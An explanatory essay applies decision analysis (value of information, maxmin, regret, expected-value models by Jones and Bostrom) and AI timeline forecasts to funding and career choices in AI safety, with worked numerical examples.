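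The frontier still doesn't show how much is at stake. *Limitations of acceptability curves for presenting uncertainty in cost-effectiveness analysis*, a 2007 paper in *Medical Decision Making*, points out that very different combinations of costs and effects can produce the same curve. A programme with a 70% chance of winning by 1 and a 30% chance of losing by 5 looks the same, at that price, as one with a 70% chance of winning by 5 and a 30% chance of losing by 1, even though the first has an expected value of −0.8 and the second +3.2.

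### When to find out first

The public campaign has an 80% chance of gaining 1 and a 20% chance of losing 10, so on present knowledge the best choice is to do nothing, which is worth 0. If somebody could say for certain how the campaign would turn out, the funder would run it only if it was going to succeed:

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8

The value of perfect information is the difference between these two results, 0.8 − 0 = 0.8. The funder would not run a campaign with a negative expected value, so the amount to subtract is 0 rather than the campaign's −1.2, which would wrongly give 2. No study of the campaign can be worth more than 0.8.

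Real studies are sometimes wrong. Suppose the funder can ask a former official, who recognises good campaigns and bad ones equally reliably:

| How often the official is right | Credence in the campaign if he approves | Value of asking him |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90.3% | 0 |
| 80% | 94.1% | 0.24 |
| 90% | 97.3% | 0.52 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.8 |

If he is right 90% of the time, there is a 72% chance that the campaign is good and he approves it, and a 2% chance that it is bad and he approves it. Asking him is worth 0.72 × 1 − 0.02 × 10 = 0.52. If he is right only 70% of the time, his approval raises the credence from 80% to 90.3%, still below the 90.9% threshold. The funder would do nothing even if he approved, so there is no point in asking him.

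A soft credence isn't enough to justify more research, because it may move without changing the decision. The funder might expect her 10% credence in the research idea to move a lot, but she would still fund the grant as long as it stayed above 3%. Perfect information about the idea would be worth 3 − 2.1 = 0.9, but the cheapest way to get it may be to fund the idea and see what happens. The University of York's *Characterising uncertainty and value of information in health care decisions* reports that researchers there have worked out how methods like these can help set priorities for medical research in the US.

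Waiting makes sense if the information will arrive anyway and the opportunity will still be there. The baker's lease had an expected value of €23,000 if she signed straight away. If she could wait to find out whether the station would open in time, with the same gains and losses, she would sign only if it would. Waiting would then be worth 0.7 × €50,000 = €35,000, so she could pay the landlord up to €12,000 to hold the shop. But if there is more than a 34% chance that somebody else takes the shop while she waits, she should sign now. Some opportunities in AI policy also close, for instance when a parliament finishes drafting a law.

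A small, reversible step can be better than either acting or waiting. Suppose the funder tries the campaign in one region first, at a tenth of the size, where it would gain 0.1 or lose 1. On its own, the trial has an expected value of −0.12. But if it goes well, she can run the rest of the campaign and gain another 0.9:

0.8 × (0.1 + 0.9) − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6

This works only if the trial is a reliable guide to the full campaign and a smaller campaign does less damage. If a small campaign would offend the ministry as badly as a large one, the trial risks the full loss of 10 and the expected value is back at −1.2. A pilot of the China programme could have this problem, since one clumsy conference might do all the damage.

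### When the numbers are weak

So far the adviser has used a single credence of 56%. If pressed, she might say that anything from 30% to 80% seems reasonable. For the board that would pay $30 million, the programme's expected value is −$1 million at 30% and +$14 million at 80%. What should the foundation do?

One answer is to act on the best guess. *Climate Change Assessments* (Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, 2017) quotes the philosopher John Broome, who tells climate policymakers to "stick with expected value theory" and do their best with the probabilities. The foundation would use 56% and pay. The main objection is that this makes a guess look like knowledge, and policymakers may reasonably refuse to bet a lot on a guess. Weighting each probability in the range by how much one trusts it adds no caution, because the weighted average of the expected values equals the expected value at the weighted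 average probability.

Maxmin expected utility is a more cautious rule. (Utility here means how much an outcome matters to the person choosing.) The foundation works out each option's expected value under every probability in the range, then chooses the option whose lowest expected value is highest. The lowest is −$1 million for paying and 0 for keeping the money, so the foundation keeps the money. Bradley and colleagues note that the rule is arguably too cautious, because it ignores everything except the worst case. The foundation would still refuse to pay if the range ran from 30% to 99%.

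A variant uses a weighted average of the lowest and highest results. With equal weights, paying comes to $6.5 million, and the foundation would pay unless it put more than 93% of the weight on the worst case. This rule is less extreme, but the board has to choose a degree of pessimism, and it can't base that choice on evidence about China.

Robust decision making, an approach that researchers at the RAND Corporation developed for long-term planning, puts off the question of probabilities. Analysts run each plan through many possible futures, look for the ones in which it fails, and revise it until it does acceptably well across most of them. They can compare plans by regret, which is how much worse a plan does in some future than the best plan for that future would have done. In this invented example, the figures are in millions of dollars:

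| | Full programme | Small pilot | Keep the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| The programme works | +20 | +6 | 0 |
| It misses its target | −10 | −1 | 0 |
| It turns Chinese researchers against AI safety | −40 | −4 | 0 |
| Largest regret | 40 | 14 | 20 |

The pilot has the smallest maximum regret, but this result depends on which futures are in the table. If the analysts add one in which someone from the programme helps prevent a disaster, worth $200 million with the full programme and $60 million with the pilot, the pilot's largest regret rises to $140 million and that of keeping the money rises to $200 million. The full programme now looks best by this method, though nobody has said how likely that future is. Leaving it out because it is far-fetched would be a judgement about probability, which the method was meant to postpone.

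Under the philosopher Brian Hill's rule, decisions with higher stakes require firmer beliefs. Bradley and colleagues compare building a nuclear plant near a town with riding a bus without a ticket. Both might have a small, uncertain chance of a bad outcome (an accident or a fine). If the accident is 100,000 times worse than the fine, and nuclear energy is 100,000 times better than a free ride, expected value and maxmin must give the same answer in both cases. But it seems sensible to be more careful about the nuclear plant.

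Under Hill's rule, a person has nested probability ranges and is more confident in the wider ones. The stakes determine which range she uses, and she applies a rule such as maxmin to it. Suppose the adviser has some confidence that the right probability is between 45% and 65%, and much more confidence that it is between 30% and 80%. The foundation might use the narrow range for a $100,000 version of the programme, where success is worth $200,000 and failure costs $100,000. The expected value is $35,000 even at 45%, so the foundation funds it. For the $10 million programme, it uses the wide range. The expected value at 30% is −$1 million, so it keeps the money.

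The rule only needs confidence to be ranked from lower to higher, which is roughly what the IPCC's confidence levels provide. But the user must still choose how to measure the stakes, how much confidence those stakes require, and which rule to apply at the end. A foundation might also be able to get around the rule by splitting a $10 million programme into a hundred small grants and approving each one on the narrow range. The use of confidence levels in decisions is still disputed. *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment* (Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, 2025) defends a related proposal for the IPCC's language against a critic who recommended not adopting it.

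Maxmin favours keeping the money here, as does Hill's rule when the stakes are high, because keeping it is assigned a certain value of 0. But if the programme might help prevent a catastrophe, keeping the money also has a bad worst case, and it is no longer obvious which choice is cautious.

### How much to spend: Jones's model

The economist Charles Jones asked how much society should spend on preventing an AI catastrophe. He starts from the value that US agencies place on an average American life when they write safety rules, which is about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per person (about $85,000). He also mentions the Covid-19 pandemic, when the US faced a mortality risk of about 0.3% and gave up nearly 4% of GDP, though he doubts that 4% was the ideal amount.

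In the model in Jones (2025), *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, a single risk of extinction arrives at the end of a decade, and people can give up some consumption before then to reduce it. They stop where another dollar of consumption is worth as much as the safety it would buy. The baseline gives no weight to future generations, and the answer is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones then changed one input at a time:

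| Input | Baseline | Lower value, and best share of GDP | Higher value, and best share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk if nobody spends anything | 1% | 0.5%: 8.3% | 2%: 23.2% |
| Share of the risk that spending could ever remove | 50% | 20%: 5.9% | 80%: 20.8% |
| Share of that removable risk that one year's GDP would remove | 50% | 20%: 7.2% | 80%: 12.5% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million: 8.3% | $15 million: 20.2% |
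| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5: 16.9% | 20: 10.2% |

If spending is very effective, the best share falls from 15.8% to 12.5%, because less money achieves most of the benefit. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raises the best share to 29.5%.

Every answer in the table is above 5%, which makes the result look more robust than it is. Under Jones's approximate condition, some spending is worthwhile if the product of three numbers is above 1: the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove (0.5), the number of years (10), and the value of the lives that the removable risk threatens (0.6 of a year's GDP). At the baseline the product is 3, so by this approximation any extinction risk above about a third of 1% would justify some spending. But if a year's GDP would remove only 10% of the removable risk, the product falls to 0.6 and the best amount is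 zero, with the extinction risk still at 1%.

So the conclusion depends most on how well the spending works, which is also the input with the least evidence. The value of a life comes from government practice, and Jones can at least compare his 1% with surveys of AI researchers. He chose 50% for the effect of spending a year's GDP on safety, and tried values from 0 to 99%. A government that wants to use this model would learn more from one good study of how well safety spending works than from another survey about the probability of doom.

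Jones also ran 10 million simulations in which he drew the uncertain inputs at random. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs, but zero in 33.1%. The 8.1% isn't quite a recommendation, because a government has to choose one share without knowing which inputs are correct, and the average of the best answers need not be the best single answer. Jones said in an interview for Stanford's business school by Gilson (2026) that he couldn't give the exact right number.

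Jones (2025) summarises in a set of slides his earlier model of whether to develop AI at all if it would bring fast growth and a one-time chance of killing everyone. If each doubling of consumption is worth the same to people, they should accept a risk as high as 33%. If extra consumption matters much less to them once they are rich, they should accept 2% or less. But if AI would also halve death rates, even those people should accept about 25%. The acceptable risk varies by a factor of ten or more depending on these assumptions, none of which is about how likely a catastrophe is.

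### When to launch: Bostrom's model

Longer lives matter even more in Bostrom (2026), *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom counts only the interests of people who are alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and about 1,400 with it, because medicine would keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

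(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. This is the threshold formula again. The benefit is 1,360 years and the loss is 40, so the launch needs only a 40/1,400, or 2.9%, chance of going well.

The 97% figure depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 33%.

Bostrom also considers delaying the launch while safety research lowers the risk. During the delay, people keep dying of old age and disease, at a rate of about 2.5% a year if they have 40 years left on average. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best time to launch in the simplest version of the model is when the risk has fallen to about 19%. At that point, another year of research would lower the risk by about 2 percentage points, but about 2% of people would die that year who would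 have survived and benefited from an immediate launch.

These are some of the best waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Each column after the third adds one assumption to the one before it:

| Risk if launched today | Risk removed each year | Counting years of life only | Discounting future years by 3% a year | Life after launch is twice as good | People dislike gambling with years of life |
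|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | A tenth | 8 months | 2.6 years | No wait | 1.1 years |
| 50% | A hundredth | No wait | 29.1 years | No wait | 4.4 years |
| 50% | A tenth | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 80% | A hundredth | 14.3 years | 75.8 years | 27.1 years | 31.7 years |

In the second row, the best wait rises from zero to 29 years and then falls back to zero, although the probability of catastrophe is 50% throughout. The best wait also depends on the rate of safety progress. When progress is very slow, an early launch is often better because waiting reduces the risk only a little, and when progress is very fast, a short wait is enough. With a risk of 50% and only years of life counted, the best wait is 9.4 years if research removes a tenth of the risk each year and 1.7 years if it removes nine-tenths.

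Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after a system capable of AGI exists, since researchers can then study that system. In many versions of his model, the best course is therefore to develop AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely. He lists many ways a pause could backfire, including secret development and a ban that never ends, and says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

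One version of the model adds safety tests, which makes the decision a problem about the value of information. The decision-maker starts out thinking the risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. The tests are crude. A system with a 20% risk of catastrophe fails a given test 20% of the time. In one scenario, testing delays the average launch from 1.3 to 3.2 years after AGI becomes possible and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another, it brings the average launch forward from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%, because systems that keep passing don't have to wait as long. Both are improvements by the model's standard. Bostrom adds that the value of testing depends on whether the people in charge would stop if a system failed a test.

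The mathematician Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, read the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and called that position abhorrent in the present circumstances. Most of the distance between Bostrom and someone who would never accept a 20% risk probably comes from the decision to count only people alive today, which he made openly and for this paper only. Suppose we also count future people, and assume that they will exist with or without superintelligence as long as nothing kills everyone first. If their lives add 10,000 years for each person alive now, roughly 125 more generations of the same size, the condition becomes

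(1 − x) × 11,400 > 10,040

and the highest acceptable risk drops from 97% to 12%. With 100,000 years it is 1.3%.

In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) considered the trade-off from humanity's point of view and was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble. Binder also found that selfish people who want to survive should accept even larger risks. Better safety techniques might lead them to launch sooner, so spreading those techniques wouldn't always make a catastrophe less likely.

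## Using a whole timeline distribution instead of one date

Most people who want to influence how AI turns out have to choose what to do long before they know when it will arrive. A graduate deciding between a job and another degree needs a timeline distribution like the baker's, with a probability for each period in which the event might happen. So does a foundation deciding whether to fund research posts until 2030. Forecasters publish new distributions for AI every few months, but in 2026 their middle dates ranged from 2027 to 2050.

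### Check the milestone first

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts when AI will reach several milestones. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an automated coder as AI so useful that a company building AGI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's November forecast, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), covers two more demanding milestones. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, which exists when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without any AI. The second is top-expert-dominating AI, which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

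Metaculus, a website where anyone can post forecasts, has two well-known questions about general AI. To count as "weakly general AI", a system has to do well in a typed conversation test and in school mathematics, and play an old video game. The question about the "first general AI system" has a harder conversation test and requires enough skill with a robot to assemble a model car. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

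| Forecaster | Date of forecast (2026) | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | April | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 |
| Brendan Halstead, AI Futures Project | August | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| AI Futures Project, all forecasters | November | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, all forecasters | November | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
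| Metaculus users | July | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus users | July | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May | AGI | Median 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May | AGI | Median 2047, if it arrives before 2100 |

Changing the milestone while keeping the same forecasters can show how much of the spread comes from definitions. On Metaculus, the harder question has a date about four years later. The milestone can also change who seems to have short timelines. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the April update had an earlier date than Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project for the automated coder, but a later one for top-expert-dominating AI.

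Forecasters also disagree about when the same milestone will be reached. In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, the median expert gives a 20% chance that it will be feasible to automate all tasks or occupations by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103. But for 2048, a quarter of the experts gave less than 1% and another quarter gave more than 60%.

The gap between the AI Futures Project's and the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasts also seems to reflect mostly real disagreement. Beating top experts is harder than beating a 90th-percentile professional, although "every occupation" is stricter than "virtually all tasks". These differences in definition are unlikely to add up to 20 years. On this evidence, definitions probably explain a few years of the gap between 2027 and 2050, and disagreement about how fast AI will improve explains most of the rest.

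Readers also need to check what a forecast assumes. The dates in the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), for example, now assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 on that assumption, and a 25% chance of a slowdown that would rule it out. Their overall probability is 0.75 × 60% = 45%, and they should plan with that figure unless they are deciding whether to push for a slowdown.

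The institute's 2050 is the median date under a different condition, that AGI arrives before 2100. Its panel gave a median 80% chance of that, so the chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 50% = 40%. The date by which the panel thinks AGI is more likely than not must therefore be later than 2050.

A planner should use the milestone after which her plan would stop working or stop mattering. If she trains software engineers, that might be the automated coder. Someone writing a book for government ministers probably has until AI changes who makes the decisions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists several other events that people may mean when they talk about timelines, including a "Point of No Return" after which human decisions no longer change the outcome.

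### Forecasts go out of date

The table dates the superhuman AI researcher, the more demanding milestone, earlier than the automated coder because the forecasts come from different months. On 5 November 2026, METR, a research group that tests AI systems, published a report on how fast AI was improving at Anthropic. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and concluded that progress was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI.

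Lifland and colleagues worked out that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been less than 4% even in their most aggressive model. Lifland's median for the superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

Mowshowitz thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is slightly less than 50% likely. Anthropic redacted the most important data in METR's report, so outsiders can't check it properly. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites data from inside OpenAI and Google, where AI seems to handle much shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts imply. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that most forecasters have recently expected too little progress.

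A planner doesn't have to settle this before using a distribution. She could take a weighted average of several people's probabilities for each period. The resulting distribution will usually be wider than any one person's. She should write down the month each forecast appeared and expect to revise her average.

### Why the late dates stretch so far

The August update has a simple model that shows where a date comes from. It uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that the extra part (uplift minus 1) was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The extra part therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

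log₂(19) = 4.25 doublings

4.25 × 5 months = 21 months

That gives May 2028. If the true doubling time is half as long, the date is almost 11 months earlier, in the middle of 2027. If it is twice as long, the date is 21 months later, in early 2030. Doubling the doubling time therefore moves the date about twice as far as halving it, which is one reason timeline distributions have long tails on the late side.

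An earlier version of the group's model, based on the length of tasks that AI can complete, depended even more on one input. This was a parameter for whether each doubling of that length gets easier than the last. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) warns that changing this parameter could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures Project added coding uplift partly to avoid this problem.

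The model itself may also be wrong. For his own forecast, Halstead lowered its probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. He had specific doubts, such as whether unreliable AI would delay progress, but he also wanted to allow for problems nobody had thought of.

### Ord's case for broad timelines

In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord says that most people should spread their probability over a wide range of dates and stop arguing over whether timelines are short or long. Informed people disagree a lot, and anyone with a narrow distribution has to believe that nearly all of those who disagree are wrong. Many forecasters also have broad distributions, including some with a reputation for confident short timelines.

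Ord's main example is Kokotajlo's distribution for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. When Ord wrote, it peaked in 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord imagines explaining this to a policymaker, who concludes that Kokotajlo has no idea when such AI will arrive. That slightly understates how informative the distribution is, but Ord thinks it is a much better summary than "four years", which most people would take to mean between three and five.

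Ord's median is 2038 for AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if misaligned. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. Someone with this distribution can truthfully say that the world might change completely within a few years, and also that it will more likely take 10 to 20 years. Ord suspects that some people who seem to disagree about timelines are each mentioning only one of these claims.

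A broad distribution doesn't justify picking the date you prefer. Ord compares a government minister who does this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He also thinks waiting for certainty is a mistake, because certainty will probably come too late for anything except a crude response. METR's report shows that useful evidence can arrive in the meantime, but after reading it, forecasters still disagreed about whether a superhuman AI researcher was likely in 2027.

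### Planning for the likeliest term

Ord divides Kokotajlo's distribution by US presidential term. It gives a 28% chance that the milestone arrives in the current term, which ends in January 2029, 35% for the next term, 13% for the one after and 24% for all later terms. If a plan assumes the next term, the most likely one, there is still a 65% chance that the milestone arrives in a different one.

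How much that costs depends on how quickly the returns to spending fall. Suppose a funder has $100 million and four projects, each useful only if AI reaches the milestone in one particular period. Spending four times as much on a project does only twice as much good, so $25 million buys 5 units and $100 million buys 10:

| How the funder spends $100 million | Current term (28%) | Next term (35%) | Term after that (13%) | Later (24%) | Expected good |
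|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on the likeliest term | 0 | $100m | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Equal shares | $25m | $25m | $25m | $25m | 5.0 |
| Close to the best split | $28m | $45m | $6m | $21m | 5.2 |

Even an equal split, which ignores the probabilities, does over 40% more good than spending everything on the most likely term. The best split is only slightly better, so a funder shouldn't spend long arguing over whether the next term should get 35% or 30%.

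If returns didn't fall at all, so that every $10 million bought one unit, spending everything on the next term would be worth 0.35 × 10 = 3.5, and equal shares only 2.5. A person with one career is often closer to this situation than a foundation is. She can't divide her time among every kind of world and expect to be good at all of them, so it may make sense for her to specialise while the field as a whole spreads its efforts.

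The most likely period also depends on where the boundaries are. If Ord had combined the last two columns, "after January 2033" would have had 37%, more than the next term. Kokotajlo's beliefs would have been the same, but someone who always plans for the most likely period would have switched plans.

Kokotajlo's beliefs have changed since then. In November, every forecaster in his group gave at least a 35% chance of reaching the same milestone before 2028, assuming no slowdown. The current term ends a year later, so the probability they give to reaching it by the end of the term must also be at least 35%, compared with the 28% that Ord reported for him. Any strategy document that uses Ord's split now needs updating.

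### How a scenario became a prediction

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described in detail a scenario in which AI takes over its own development during 2027. They presented it as one of many possible futures. In November 2025 they added a note saying that, when they published, 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year and their medians had been somewhat later.

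The note simplifies how the year was chosen. Lifland, one of the authors, recalled in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. By the time they published, the year was the authors' mode, but readers couldn't see that change from the "2027" on the cover. In the launch post, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander asked whether the team really thought things would move this fast and answered "Sort of no".

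Ord says many media outlets still reported the scenario as a sharp prediction. He expects some people to dismiss its authors, or everyone who worries about AI, if 2027 passes without incident. Academics may hope readers take a named year as a median, but Ord thinks most people treat it as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened.

Later reports had similar problems. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) complained that news articles about their updated forecasts contained "substantial errors". In autumn 2026, the Turkish newspaper Sözcü published *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı* with a headline saying "it will start in 2028". The article gave Kokotajlo's estimate of about 50% for superintelligence by 2029 and said mass unemployment would begin between 2028 and 2030.

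Forecasters do this too, not just journalists. The full title of the AI Futures Project's November update says it looks like the intelligence explosion (the rapid improvement of AI by AI) "Will Happen in 2027 After All". Readers have to open the post to find the 35% to 65% estimate and the assumption that nobody slows down. If 2027 is uneventful because companies pause, the forecasters could fairly say that their condition wasn't met, but few people who remember only the title will accept that defense.

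Scenarios have another problem that distributions avoid. An author who writes one period at a time may choose the most likely next event at every step and end up with an unlikely story. Suppose AI has to pass four stages, and each has a 60% chance of taking six months and a 40% chance of taking two years, independently of the others. An author who picks the most likely time for each stage will write a story that takes two years. But the chance that all four stages go that fast is only 0.6⁴, or 13%, and the median total is five years.

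Such a story can still be useful. A city can rehearse for a flood that has a 13% chance of happening, and a concrete scenario may reveal problems that a curve doesn't. But a scenario should come with its author's probability that events will move at least that fast. Mowshowitz similarly thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it has no fallback in case 2027 turns out to be too early.

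### A book that takes five years

Ord considers whether there is still time to write a book about the risks from AI. He thinks a book needs about five years to have a real impact, since the author has to plan it, find a publisher, write it and then wait for people to read it. He gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within those five years. If the book is worthless in that case and as valuable as he expected otherwise, it keeps 80% of its original expected value:

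0.8 × full value + 0.2 × 0 = 80% of full value

Using a median as a deadline overvalues projects that finish just before it and greatly undervalues projects that finish just after it. Someone who planned with only Ord's median, 2038, would not reduce their estimate of the book's value at all, because the book has its impact years earlier. With Kokotajlo's earlier median of 2030, the same method would make a book begun in 2026 worthless, because it would not have its impact until 2031. But Kokotajlo's distribution left a 37% chance that the milestone would come after January 2033, and some chance that it would come in 2031 or 2032, so the book would have kept more than a third of its value.

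Even with an 80% chance of being in time, the book is worth writing only if it beats what the author could do instead. If the alternative has its effect immediately, the book needs to be at least 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as valuable, before discounting for the chance that it comes too late. With a 50% chance of being in time it would need to be twice as valuable, and with 37% about 2.7 times.

That may be less than it sounds, because people's best option is often several times better than their second best. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes 5 to 10 years to pay off, it would still be their best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines. He almost didn't write *The Precipice*, his earlier book about threats to humanity's future, because he feared AGI was too close, and he is now very glad he wrote it. One book that arrived in time is weak evidence that the next one will,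 but it illustrates what a person can lose by treating an early date as certain.

The 80% figure doesn't account for how long a book has to influence people before transformative AI arrives. A book that begins to have an impact six months before then will probably achieve less than one that has had ten years, so the full deduction should be somewhat larger than a fifth. The calculation also treats work done now and later as equally valuable, but Ord says that AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be, and that this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late.

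### A master's degree, calculated three ways

*Timelines to what?*, by Coefficient Giving (the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy), covers both timeline probabilities and the value of working at different times. In its example, a graduate is deciding whether to take a job in AI policy in January 2027 or study for a master's in public policy until December 2028. The degree would make her 40% more effective until the end of 2036. After that, it would make no difference because the rest of her CV would matter more.

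The first method uses one date, the end of 2033. If transformative AI arrives then, she gets seven years of work by starting now. With the degree she gets five years, each worth 1.4 years without it, so the options are tied at 5 × 1.4 = 7.

The post then replaces the date with a distribution, and the degree barely wins. A different distribution can give a different answer. Suppose she uses the probabilities that Ord reported for Kokotajlo, and assumes that AI arrives in January 2028, 2031 or 2035 if it comes in one of the first three terms:

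| AI arrives | Probability | Value of starting now | Value with the degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2028 | 28% | 1 | 0 |
| January 2031 | 35% | 4 | 2 × 1.4 = 2.8 |
| January 2035 | 13% | 8 | 6 × 1.4 = 8.4 |
| After 2036 | 24% | 10 | 8 × 1.4 = 11.2 |
| Expected value | | 5.1 | 4.8 |

The job is better, but only by about 7%. If she had used the single date of January 2031, she would have compared 4 with 2.8 and concluded that the degree was 30% worse. Using a single date leaves out the chance that she will have a long career, in which case the degree would be the better choice.

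Both methods assume that her work stops mattering when AI reaches some level of ability. *Timelines to what?* instead proposes looking at when people make the most important decisions about AI. They may already have made some, and they will make others after AI has become very powerful, such as how to use it. The post takes its estimates from Ryan Greenblatt, the researcher who publishes figures close to his independent impression. He put 15% of the importance of these decisions before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later.

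These percentages are shares of importance, not probabilities that AI will arrive in each period. Greenblatt gave a roughly 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by March 2031, but he assigned only 40% of the importance to the years before 2033. Someone who treated March 2031 as a deadline would give too little weight to the years after it.

For the second method, the graduate adds up the importance of the periods in which she would be working. The years after 2036 count equally for both options, so she can leave them out:

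Job now: 15 + 25 + 20 = 60

Degree first: 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63

This time the degree comes out 5% better. She misses the first 15 points, but gains 18 from being more effective over the next eight years.

The third method adds what Forethought calls leverage, the good that a given effort does if a particular timeline turns out to be the real one. *Timelines to what?* gives work three times the usual leverage in worlds where the key decisions come before 2029, and a third of it where they come after 2036, partly because fewer people are working on the problem now. The calculation multiplies each period's importance by its leverage, and then scales the results so that they add up to 100%:

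| Period | Importance | Leverage | Product | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15 | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25 | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20 | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40 | 1/3 | 13.3 | 13% |

Starting the job now is worth 44 + 24 + 19 = 87, and taking the degree first is worth 1.4 × (24 + 19), or about 60, so starting now is much better. The post compares the choice to fighting a fire, where it is better to arrive immediately with a weaker hose than later with a stronger one.

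The change from a narrow win for the degree to a heavy loss comes entirely from the 3. To see how high the pre-2029 multiplier must be, call it m and leave the one for 2029–2036 at 1. The job is better when

15m + 45 > 63

which is true for any m above 1.2. The multiplier for the years after 2036 has no effect on this choice, because the degree makes no difference by then. So the graduate doesn't need to believe that early work has three times the leverage. If she thinks it has even a quarter more, she should take the job.

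This multiplier is also the least supported number in the calculation. The 3 and the 1/3 come from a 2024 survey of Coefficient Giving's own staff, which asked a slightly different question, and the post calls them quite possibly "totally wrong". It also says that the arguments for larger differences in leverage seem about as good as those for smaller ones. A careful reader could accept everything else in the example and still choose the degree because she thinks early work has no special advantage.

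The same inequality gives the boost that the degree would need. To make up for the missed years, it has to add 15m points over a period worth 45, so it must make her more effective by m/3:

| Leverage before 2029, compared with 2029–2036 | Boost the degree needs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33% |
| 1.2 | 40% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 100% |

A graduate can learn about the right-hand column by asking employers what they let people do with and without the degree. If they tell her the degree would double her influence, it is competitive even with a multiplier of 3. If they say it would raise it by only 20%, the degree is the worse choice even with a multiplier of 1, and she can ignore the dispute about leverage.

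She should also check the 15% for the years before 2029. If she moves 3 points of importance there from 2029–2036, the job scores 18 + 42 = 60 and the degree scores 1.4 × 42 = 58.8, even with equal leverage in both periods. Someone who believes the AI Futures Project's November forecast would probably move more than 3 points, and could turn down the degree without a leverage multiplier. Someone who finds Naam's data more convincing might move a few points the other way, and would then have to decide how much more a year of work is worth before 2029 than after it.

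## Choosing between work for early and for late arrival of transformative AI

The graduate's choice between a job and a master's degree depended on how much more a year of work achieves if AI arrives early. A foundation choosing between grants has the same problem. For each project, it can multiply the probability of each scenario by the project's leverage (the good it would do in that scenario) and add up the results.

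Suppose the board gives transformative AI a 30% chance of arriving early and a 70% chance of arriving late, and can afford one of two projects:

| | Good done if AI arrives early (30%) | Good done if AI arrives late (70%) | Expected good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models inside an AI company | 10 | 2 | 4.4 |
| Building the AI safety community in China | 1 | 5 | 3.8 |

The board should pay for the testing, even though it thinks AI will probably arrive late. This depends on the estimate in the top row that the testing would do 2 units of good after a late arrival. If it would do only 1, its expected value would be 3.7, slightly below that of the China programme.

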